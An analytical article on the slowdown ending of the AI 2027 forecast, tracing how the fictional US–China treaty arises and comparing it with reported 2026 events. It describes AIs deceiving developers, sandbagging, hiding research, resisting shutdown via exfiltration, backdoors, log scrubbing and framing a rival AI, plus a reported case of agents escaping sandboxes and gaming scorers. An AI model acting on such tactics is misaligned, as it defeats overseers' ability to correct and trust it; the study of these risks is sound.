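# The US–China treaty in the slowdown ending of AI 2027

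## What AI 2027 is and when its treaty happens

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to about 2030, told as a story in dated chapters. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. Its many readers included US Vice President JD Vance, according to *First look* (Axios, 2026).

In the story, an American company builds AI systems that take over its own research, while a Chinese rival follows close behind. In October 2027 a committee has to decide whether to continue, and the story has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and AIs that are no longer under anyone's control kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes to slow down, people stay in charge, and the United States and China agree to a treaty in July 2028. Two superintelligent AIs negotiate the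 terms, and both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that enforce the treaty.

### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in 2025. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had published a similar forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021 and later worked at OpenAI. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Alexander recounted in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

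A first draft already existed by then. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he wrote it in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time and produced the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending. The team then threw the draft away and started again, "many times" according to the print edition. The foreword to the web edition adds that the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

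The team wrote the race ending first, then went back to the fork and wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland described this as assuming success and asking what it would look like. For a while they tried to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were too short to make the AIs safe. They couldn't make it realistic, because a long slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to justify, presumably including an early agreement between Washington and Beijing. So they settled for a short slowdown and a late treaty. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

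### The companies, the models and a few terms

AI 2027 calls the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese one DeepCent, both fictional names chosen to avoid singling out a real firm. Much of the plot depends on compute, the processing power of AI chips, which AI 2027 measures as a share of the world's total. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20%, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent.

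AI 2027 measures the speed of research with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from adding more chips, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress. When OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, its algorithms improve ten times as fast but its compute grows at the usual rate, so its overall AI progress is only about five times as fast (the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5). By August, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has 10.

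OpenBrain's model of September 2027, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training, which mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks and, outside a few checkable subjects, could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. The scenario compares the result to a chief executive who wants profit and tolerates regulations as a constraint. Agent-4 understands that its aims conflict with OpenBrain's and secretly plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4.

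From October 2027, the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and US officials, controls OpenBrain. The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts a new line of models. Safer-1 is weaker than Agent-4 and still misaligned, but it reasons in English that researchers can read, so it has little chance to plot unnoticed. Safer-2's reasoning is just as readable, and it has the goals its makers intended. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-4, in April 2028, is a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

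The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. DeepCent never stops to rebuild its AI, and its own superintelligence, DeepCent-2, arrives in mid-2028 and only pretends to serve China.

### The order of events

The dates below come from the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Everything before the October vote belongs to both endings.

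| Month | In the American project | Between the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | The White House draws up plans to give rival companies' datacentres to OpenBrain if the US lead shrinks | US diplomats sketch an AI arms-control treaty; Chinese overtures lead nowhere |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain builds Agent-4; researchers find signs of sabotage and write a memo | DeepCent is two months behind |
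| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo; the new Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down | European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, and China joins in |
| November 2027 | The President shuts down five rival projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share rises to 50% | DeepCent closes the gap |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has lost its technical lead but has five times DeepCent's compute | Talks end with "Nothing"; the US tightens export controls |
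| January 2028 | OpenBrain finishes Safer-2 | DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned and carries on |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 sets out three strategies, one of them a deal; the President chooses "We win, they lose" | China makes vague threats of war |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain builds Safer-4 | DeepCent remains close behind |
| June 2028 | Safer-4 advises the American delegation through earpieces | A summit fails over whether DeepCent-2 is misaligned |
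| July 2028 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 strike a bargain | Both governments accept the treaty |
| August 2028 | Chip factories convert to treaty-compliant chips | Both countries begin replacing their chips, in step |
| October 2028 | The robot economy keeps growing exponentially | The new chips are a significant minority of the total, and the treaty is holding |

The US and China agree to nothing until July 2028, seven months after their diplomats discuss a deal. The December 2027 chapter, titled "A U.S.-China Deal?", contains a long box on how the two sides could check each other's compliance. The diplomats go through the options, but their governments take up none of them. American policy then hardens. Two months later, the President turns down a compromise in favour of outright victory.

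The leaked memo leads to the treaty only indirectly. The leak prompts the vote, and OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. The President gives the company its rivals' chips to protect it, and China becomes alarmed enough to seek a mutual slowdown, but the talks fail. Nine months after the leak, a private offer from DeepCent-2 to Safer-4 finally produces a treaty.

The leak and a very similar deal between the two countries also happen in the race ending. Lifland placed that deal in 2028 when he summarised the plot for AXRP. In the race ending both countries' AIs are misaligned, while in the slowdown ending only China's is. So within the story, neither the leak nor the vote determines whether the United States and China make a deal, but the vote does determine whether the American AI that negotiates it is working for the Americans.

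### What the authors claim for it

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes a reminder that it is a forecast and not a recommendation. The authors endorse slowing down over racing, but they reject many of the other choices their characters make. They promised to set out their actual advice later, and did so in July 2026 with "AI 2040: Plan A", which depends on a different US–China deal.

The race ending is what seemed most plausible to the authors. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead from the same fork to people remaining in control. The July 2028 treaty is therefore part of a conditional forecast, roughly what the authors imagine happening if things go well. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that a treaty would follow failed talks.

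AI 2027 also says that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. OpenBrain has only a few months to do this, and its researchers cannot be sure that they have succeeded. Lifland said in the interview that the new approach simply turns out to have been working. If it had not been, Safer-4 would have gone into the July negotiations with aims of its own, much as in the race ending.

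The scenario also becomes harder to forecast the further ahead it goes. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, and those trends are no longer a good guide. AI 2027 estimates that it takes a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, but says this could plausibly go five times slower or faster. At October 2027 it adds a second warning, that the scenario now depends on guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Superintelligences negotiate the treaty nine months after that point.

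Lifland distinguished the broad course of the story, where the authors tried to pick what they thought most likely, from the details, which they had to fill in somehow. His example of a detail was the AIs' goals, and he recalled putting the chance of the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The treaty depends on a guess about goals, since DeepCent-2 will trade only if it wants things that Safer-4 can offer.

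### How the dates have moved

The title has misled people about when the authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of it, were later. They added a note to the foreword in November 2025 to make this clear, and published a longer correction in January 2026 after several newspapers had reported that they were confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

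That correction, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), includes a history of their median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when work on the first draft of AI 2027 began, 2028 when it was published, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 at publication to January 2035.

During 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the Automated Coder, a milestone short of AGI that is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. In an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median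 for the full automation of AI research and development. In mid-August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It had posted no newer timelines update on its blog by 24 November 2026.

None of these posts gives a new date for the treaty, but a rough one can be calculated. In the story, the treaty comes in July 2028, 39 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, the figure Kokotajlo favours, those 39 months become 52 and the treaty falls in August 2029. The full range of 70–90% gives dates from November 2028 to about the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's July estimate gives a similar date. In the story, AI can do all the cognitive work of AI research by August 2027, eleven months before the treaty. His estimate puts that milestone at the end of 2028, so the same gap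 would put the treaty in November 2029.

These dates are probably on the early side. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, but in the slowdown ending it slows down. Summits and chip factories may also not keep pace with research. The forecasts are also medians, which leave half the probability for later dates.

Moving the treaty to 2029 would also change the story's politics. In AI 2027, the treaty comes four months before the November 2028 presidential election, when the public favours a deal, and it lifts the Vice President from well behind to a five-point lead. In 2029, a new president would be weighing the offer, with that election already over.

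Real events have fallen behind the story more clearly in China than in the United States. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI efforts into one project under DeepCent. In their August review, the authors concluded that this had apparently not happened, although their estimates of China's lag (about six months) and its share of world compute (12%) still looked about right. In the story, the merger brings nearly all of China's compute to one company, so Safer-4 has a single Chinese AI to bargain with.

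## The leaked memo, the backlash in Congress and the vote to slow down

The events that lead to the treaty begin in September 2027, when OpenBrain has its previous model, Agent-3, check whether Agent-4 is trustworthy. Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. This should make them slightly worse at everything, but they do better on some alignment tasks. It looks as if Agent-4 has been deliberately doing this work badly, and the noise disrupts that effort.

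OpenBrain also has probes, tools that detect particular topics in a model's internal activity. The AI Futures Project loosely compares them to EEG scans of a brain. The probes pick up a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during unrelated work. As an experiment, researchers also deliberately made some models deceptive. OpenBrain's training didn't remove the deception, and its tests didn't reveal it.

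The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. The probes often raise false alarms, and the experiments show only that a deceptive model could go unnoticed. Agent-4 behaves well in formal tests because it can tell them apart from its daily work, which is longer and more complex. Less worried staff add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 is monitoring it in a secure datacentre. But Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and runs the company's cybersecurity, which weakens that argument.

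In an internal memo, the alignment researchers argue that OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they keep using Agent-4.

Reaching this point takes some luck. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch Agent-4. According to the footnote, it is unclear how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking, and Agent-4 might not need to lie or sabotage very much to get the successor it wants.

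### The leak and the backlash

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public first learns of Agent-4 from this article, which also describes the AI's skill at persuasion, its alarming results in bioweapons tests and its ability to do most white-collar jobs.

Americans are already unhappy about AI. By this point in the story, it does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by a percentage point in a year. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have targeted American opinion for years. After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, putting it at the top of Gallup's long-running poll on that question for the first time.

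Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority, some because of job losses and others because of misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Later, in the slowdown ending, Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to the COVID relief payments. It does nothing else that affects the plot, and no law orders OpenBrain to slow down. The story also doesn't include a Senate vote on the July 2028 treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, although presidents often avoid this requirement by using executive agreements.

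Allied governments discover that the United States has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse it of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The summits achieve nothing in either ending.

The White House acts faster than anyone else. Its officials were nervous before the leak because AI progress had repeatedly surprised them for a year, and they also worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They amend an existing contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee. They consider replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest. Then they tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight. The government presumably manages all this within a month because amending a contract needs no legislation.

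### The same vote in both endings

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover.

Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. To slow down and keep the lead, they argue, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate an "eleventh-hour treaty". Both seem extreme and unlikely to them. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

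A treaty therefore comes up in the debate as a reason against slowing down. The members who vote for the slowdown are choosing to give up the lead even though they have no deal with China and little prospect of one.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending and 6–4 to continue in the race ending, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. The AI Futures Project attributes the slowdown vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the memo, leak, subpoenas, summits and poll numbers are identical in both endings, so public pressure cannot explain the difference. The votes must differ because of what a couple of committee members think, which AI 2027 does not explain.

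The race ending shows the limits of the backlash. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. In November 2027 China, by then three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them.

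### How OpenBrain gets its proof

The committee votes to slow down but leaves Agent-4 running, because the members who want to go faster still have a lot of influence. The first step is to lock the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share. The copies had been exchanging thoughts directly in a form nobody else could read, and now they have to message each other in English on Slack. This makes it harder for them to coordinate and to lie, since each copy has to stay consistent with Agent-4's earlier lies and invent new ones to support them. Weaker models read all the messages and pick out the lies, which the alignment team uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier lie detectors because they so often flagged true statements as lies.

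The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers. It had only about ten people with at least a year's experience aligning superhuman AI, so this multiplies its expertise by five.

Then the team takes saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its past research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, a lie simple enough for each copy to come up with independently. But the questioners are experts, and when they press for details, the copies contradict each other. With the help of the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reading an AI's goals and reasoning from its internal workings. Agent-4 was hiding the solution so that it could use it to make the next model share its goals. This finally convinces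 OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and restart older models.

The committee gets proof of Agent-4's deception only because it votes to slow down first. If it had insisted on proof before voting, it would never have got any, as happens in the race ending. The interrogation also works only because Agent-4 hasn't prepared for it. An AI that knows it is deceiving its makers, and reads their research on catching deceptive AIs, could have prepared a consistent story weeks earlier.

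### Would people react this way?

Max Harms gave his own views on the whole scenario in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He admired AI 2027 and agreed with its authors that catastrophe is likely. But he thought only the race ending was realistic, and that the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He acknowledged that the authors didn't intend the slowdown ending to be realistic, but suspected that he found it even less realistic than they did.

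One reason was that he doubted Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the story's leaders do. In his experience, how much people worry about it depends mostly on what they already believed. He thought leaders used to managing humans would conclude that the AI needs better oversight, when OpenBrain actually needs to build a different kind of mind. He wasn't certain of this, because people who think more like engineers, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might have influence. He also expected the warnings to be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them.

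Harms took the poll's 20% to mean that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously". He imagined respectable commentators calling the Times hyperbolic while OpenBrain's press office offered a calmer interpretation and the President supplied other news. I think he misreads the number, because Gallup asks for the single most important problem, and someone who answers "inflation" may still be very worried about AI. First place at 20% would be an enormous amount of attention. The figure is doubtful, though, because real opinion would have to move so far to reach it.

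His remaining political objections concern events after the vote. He expected that if one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, he thought people who wanted to go faster would take the models to third countries and restart there, so only a global moratorium would work. He expected both governments to cheat. He also thought the story's election year had far too little partisanship, and that Trump might run for a third term and cause a split that would break the cooperation.

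These objections are stronger against the slowdown than against the treaty. In the story, China catches up after OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, much as Harms predicted. The later treaty relies on enforcement because both sides expect cheating. His point about third countries is harder to answer, because even after OpenBrain gets its rivals' chips, it and DeepCent together hold only about 60% of the world's AI compute. That leaves a lot for a project elsewhere.

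A related complaint is that there may be no single leader. Harms called it "very wrong" to treat one American company as months ahead of the others when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so close. In a comment on the MIRI review on the online forum LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors said he now saw the race as closer than he had thought. He still found it reasonable to guess that one company would again lead by a couple of months within a few years. If he is wrong, a vote inside one company slows down only that company, and its American rivals take the lead before DeepCent does.

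### Would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

Harms's other main objection was that Agent-4 gives up too easily. AI 2027 asks why Agent-4 would bother to escape from its datacentre when it only has to look trustworthy and wait to design its successor. Harms answered that the slowdown ending gives it a reason, because Agent-4 will have read AI 2027 and will know that a committee might shut it down. He expected it to take control of its own servers, set up measures that would trigger if anyone switched it off, and get copies of itself out. After a scandal it could campaign for recognition as a person, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might host it in return for its help.

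A commenter on the MIRI review thought escaping was the greater risk for Agent-4. If OpenBrain caught it trying to escape, the crackdown would be much harsher than for lying about research. Even if it succeeded, Agent-4 would be without OpenBrain's datacentres and far behind its competitors, and whichever AI won might eliminate the stray copies and give them nothing.

Another reader told Kokotajlo that Agent-4 could have talked or schemed its way out of the pause without escaping. Kokotajlo said he had considered this and decided not to change the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics. The committee might also make its decision about the shared memory out of Agent-4's sight and carry it out before Agent-4 could react. If Agent-4 could talk its way out, the result would be the race ending, so the objection is a reason to think the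 slowdown ending is less likely.

The reader wasn't satisfied and pointed out that doing nothing is also dangerous for Agent-4. It could hide a backdoor in the company network, let a competitor steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model) in a way it could plausibly deny, or quietly help its allies on the committee, for instance by leaking damaging information about the members who wanted to stop it. The reader also doubted that OpenBrain could secretly plan, write and test a lock on the shared memory when Agent-4 handles the company's security. Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the team's tabletop exercises, perhaps for lack of imagination, and that the first two options might be riskier than they looked. He called it the best objection the team had received.

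By early 2026 he had conceded more. In a comment on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, he wrote that a flaw in the slowdown ending was that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thought Agent-4 would realistically find some way to resist.

### A version in which it resists

That publication is a new scenario, written by a participant in a research training programme with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo. It differs from AI 2027 in two main ways. OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 fights back. Smaller changes make things easier, as aligning an AI is slightly less difficult and the US government is somewhat more competent.

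The public gets an earlier warning in this version. In mid-2027, an AI made by NeuroMorph removes a safety check to save time while updating a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the danger and didn't tell the engineers. Protests follow, and this time Congress passes legislation that requires AI companies to hand over their model weights for national security testing and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. A reader commented that the deaths would really make headlines for only a day, and that perhaps 10,000 people would have to die before attitudes changed.

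Agent-4 already has a plan when OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo about it. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, hides the traces, and allies itself with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. The memo leaks on 10 October. OpenBrain locks the shared memory as before, but the President wants better evidence and orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs and uses the tests to cast suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President has it shut down on that basis.

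By then it is too late to get rid of Agent-4, because copies survive abroad. In November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries turn down an American inspection scheme and start to use Agent-4. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI then tell Elara-3 that they will leave Earth alone if they get three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 and the White House accept, and by the end of 2027 the United States, China and a few other countries have signed an arms-control treaty on AI. The bargain over space is kept secret from most of them. Until suitable chips are ready, enforcing the treaty means switching off about 90% of the world's AI compute.

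Even with an Agent-4 that resists, the story ends with AIs striking a private bargain behind a public treaty. The similarity to AI 2027 surprised the scenario's main author, who had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. He had borrowed the idea of enforcing the treaty with an AI called Consensus-1, but wasn't sure whether the broader resemblance reflected reality or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but said that things like it happen quite often in the team's exercises.

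I take this as weak support for the treaty and fairly strong evidence against the shutdown. The support is weak because both scenarios come from the same group and one borrows from the other. Still, the new one suggests that the treaty is possible without a docile Agent-4, although people then have to bargain with the AI they tried to switch off.

### The warnings of 2026

A partial test of all this came between 7 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own sandbox, had been using an unauthorised message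 board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents took four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in a hacking test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with the logs.

These agents were pursuing a test score, while Agent-4's aim of shaping its successor is far more dangerous. But the real case looks worse than the fictional one in two respects. The evidence showed what the agents had actually done to another company, whereas OpenBrain's researchers have only odd test results and probe readings. The real case also makes OpenBrain's first move after the vote, locking the shared memory, look less secure, because that is of limited use if separated copies can find another way to communicate, as these agents did.

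The behaviour of OpenAI's agents also bears on whether Agent-4 would try to escape. Kokotajlo and the LessWrong commenter both argued that a clever AI would find escape too risky, but OpenAI's agents ran a comparable risk of discovery for much less gain. They were less capable than Agent-4 and perhaps worse at judging the odds, though that is little reassurance if AIs go through a reckless stage before they become prudent.

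The attack became public without a whistleblower. OpenAI described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and gave investigators access, and their report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

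OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". The pause was limited, and in early September, less than two months after the attack, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

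### What insiders asked for

On 28 July, two weeks after the attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. This support from company leaders differs from the scenario, in which the memo had to be leaked because a few researchers couldn't persuade their bosses.

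The letter's signatories asked for less than OpenBrain's safety team does. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter calls for preparations and does not ask for a change in the current pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no lab could risk slowing down alone. OpenBrain's leaders use the same argument to justify ignoring the memo, but the signatories wanted to solve that problem.

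The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly the head of Google DeepMind, also supported managing the pace, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that assessed the letter. Amodei went furthest, calling for a slowdown in September and describing the law he wanted in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would place outside evaluators in the labs, let the government block risky training runs, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

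Harms predicted that only alignment researchers would care when AI agents began lying to their operators and trying to escape. That prediction has proved wrong, at least within the industry, but his doubts about political leaders have been more accurate.

### What the government did

Before the letter appeared, the Trump administration had shown that it could stop a model quickly. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). As in AI 2027, the executive branch used existing powers without waiting for Congress. But in OpenAI's case, officials were concerned about how capable the model was. Controlling access to a powerful AI is a familiar task for a government, whereas the fictional committee takes the stranger step of giving up its best model because the model itself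 might be disloyal.

Proposals to slow down were less welcome. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to write the rules in their own favour. That isn't the whole government's final position, but it is very different from the reaction of the frightened White House in the story.

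Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, almost five months after the attack. Members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, it most resembles the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the scenario, the committee appears in the same month as the leak, and the treaty follows nine months later.

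A commenter on the MIRI review offered to bet at even odds that Congress would not pass any law that seriously addresses existential risk from AI within 30 months. That period ends in about October 2027, the month of the fictional leak. With three bills proposed, the bet looks riskier than it did in 2025, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

### How much the public cares

Americans are worried about AI, but few name it as the country's most important problem. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The worries crossed party lines, according to the Associated Press story of the same title (2026). Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the source of the scenario's 20% figure, AI didn't have its own row in autumn 2026. The nearest category, the advancement of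 computers and technology, was at 1%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterm elections.

A rise in the poll from about 1% to 20% in a year would be very steep, and the Hugging Face attack didn't start a rise like that. But in the story, the public has more to react to than a frightening memo. AIs have taken over a quarter of remote work by then, and mass job losses would probably move the poll more than any evidence about a model's goals.

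That kind of anger wouldn't necessarily help the people who want to shut down Agent-4. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that in May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI datacentre built in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. IFP feared that a backlash would lead to badly reasoned measures, and cited a recent proposal to ban AI datacentres as an example. The public in AI 2027 is also divided over what to demand. Some people want AI shut down, while others talk about a basic income or open-source models. A committee of ten has to turn these demands into the one decision the safety team asked for, and it does so only in the slowdown ending.

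## The compute takeover and the failed talks of December 2027

When OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, it gives up the fastest researcher it has had. Agent-4 had a progress multiplier of 70, so a month of work produced almost six years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. Safer-1 barely reaches 20, or less than two years' worth a month.

OpenBrain accepts the loss in exchange for reasoning that people can read. Agent-4 thinks in strings of numbers that carry far more information than words. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on the older Agent-2, without this ability. Other software rewords Safer-1's reasoning as the model produces it, which makes it hard for the model to hide messages in its phrasing.

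DeepCent continues at full speed. It is only two months behind at the time of the vote, partly because China stole the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain needs about three months to recover. In January it finishes Safer-2, which roughly matches the Agent-4 of October. DeepCent needs only two months to reach that level. By December, according to the AI Futures Project, the two companies have AIs of similar ability.

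### Taking the rivals' chips

In August the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. In November the President uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70%, but the part OpenBrain doesn't have is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

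DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain goes from twice its compute to five times. In earlier years, brilliant researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model. By December 2027 AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so a company with more chips can run more of them and more experiments. Even so, the advantage takes effect slowly. In February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and by then American cyberattacks are also slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

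The real Defense Production Act gives a president less power than this plan needs. Its main provision lets the President put the government's orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company that didn't want to hand its datacentres to a competitor would have a serious case. Even if it eventually lost, a court order that delayed the transfer by a few months would defeat the plan's purpose.

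AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote to its August chapter that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. So in the story they don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership.

The trailing companies' consent to the takeover makes some sense in the story. By July 2027 they know they can't compete with OpenBrain and are lobbying for rules to slow it down. They also distrust its safety record, and joining gives them a say in what it does. An executive who has already lost the race might well prefer a seat on the committee to running a company with obsolete models. But shareholders and lenders get no seats, and they could sue over nominal payments for the most valuable equipment in the world.

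Consent would be harder to get from companies as evenly matched as the leading American AI companies of 2026, since each could argue that the others should sell to it. The Trump administration's actions that year are only a partial precedent, because making Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay one is a much smaller intervention than transferring a company's computers to a rival.

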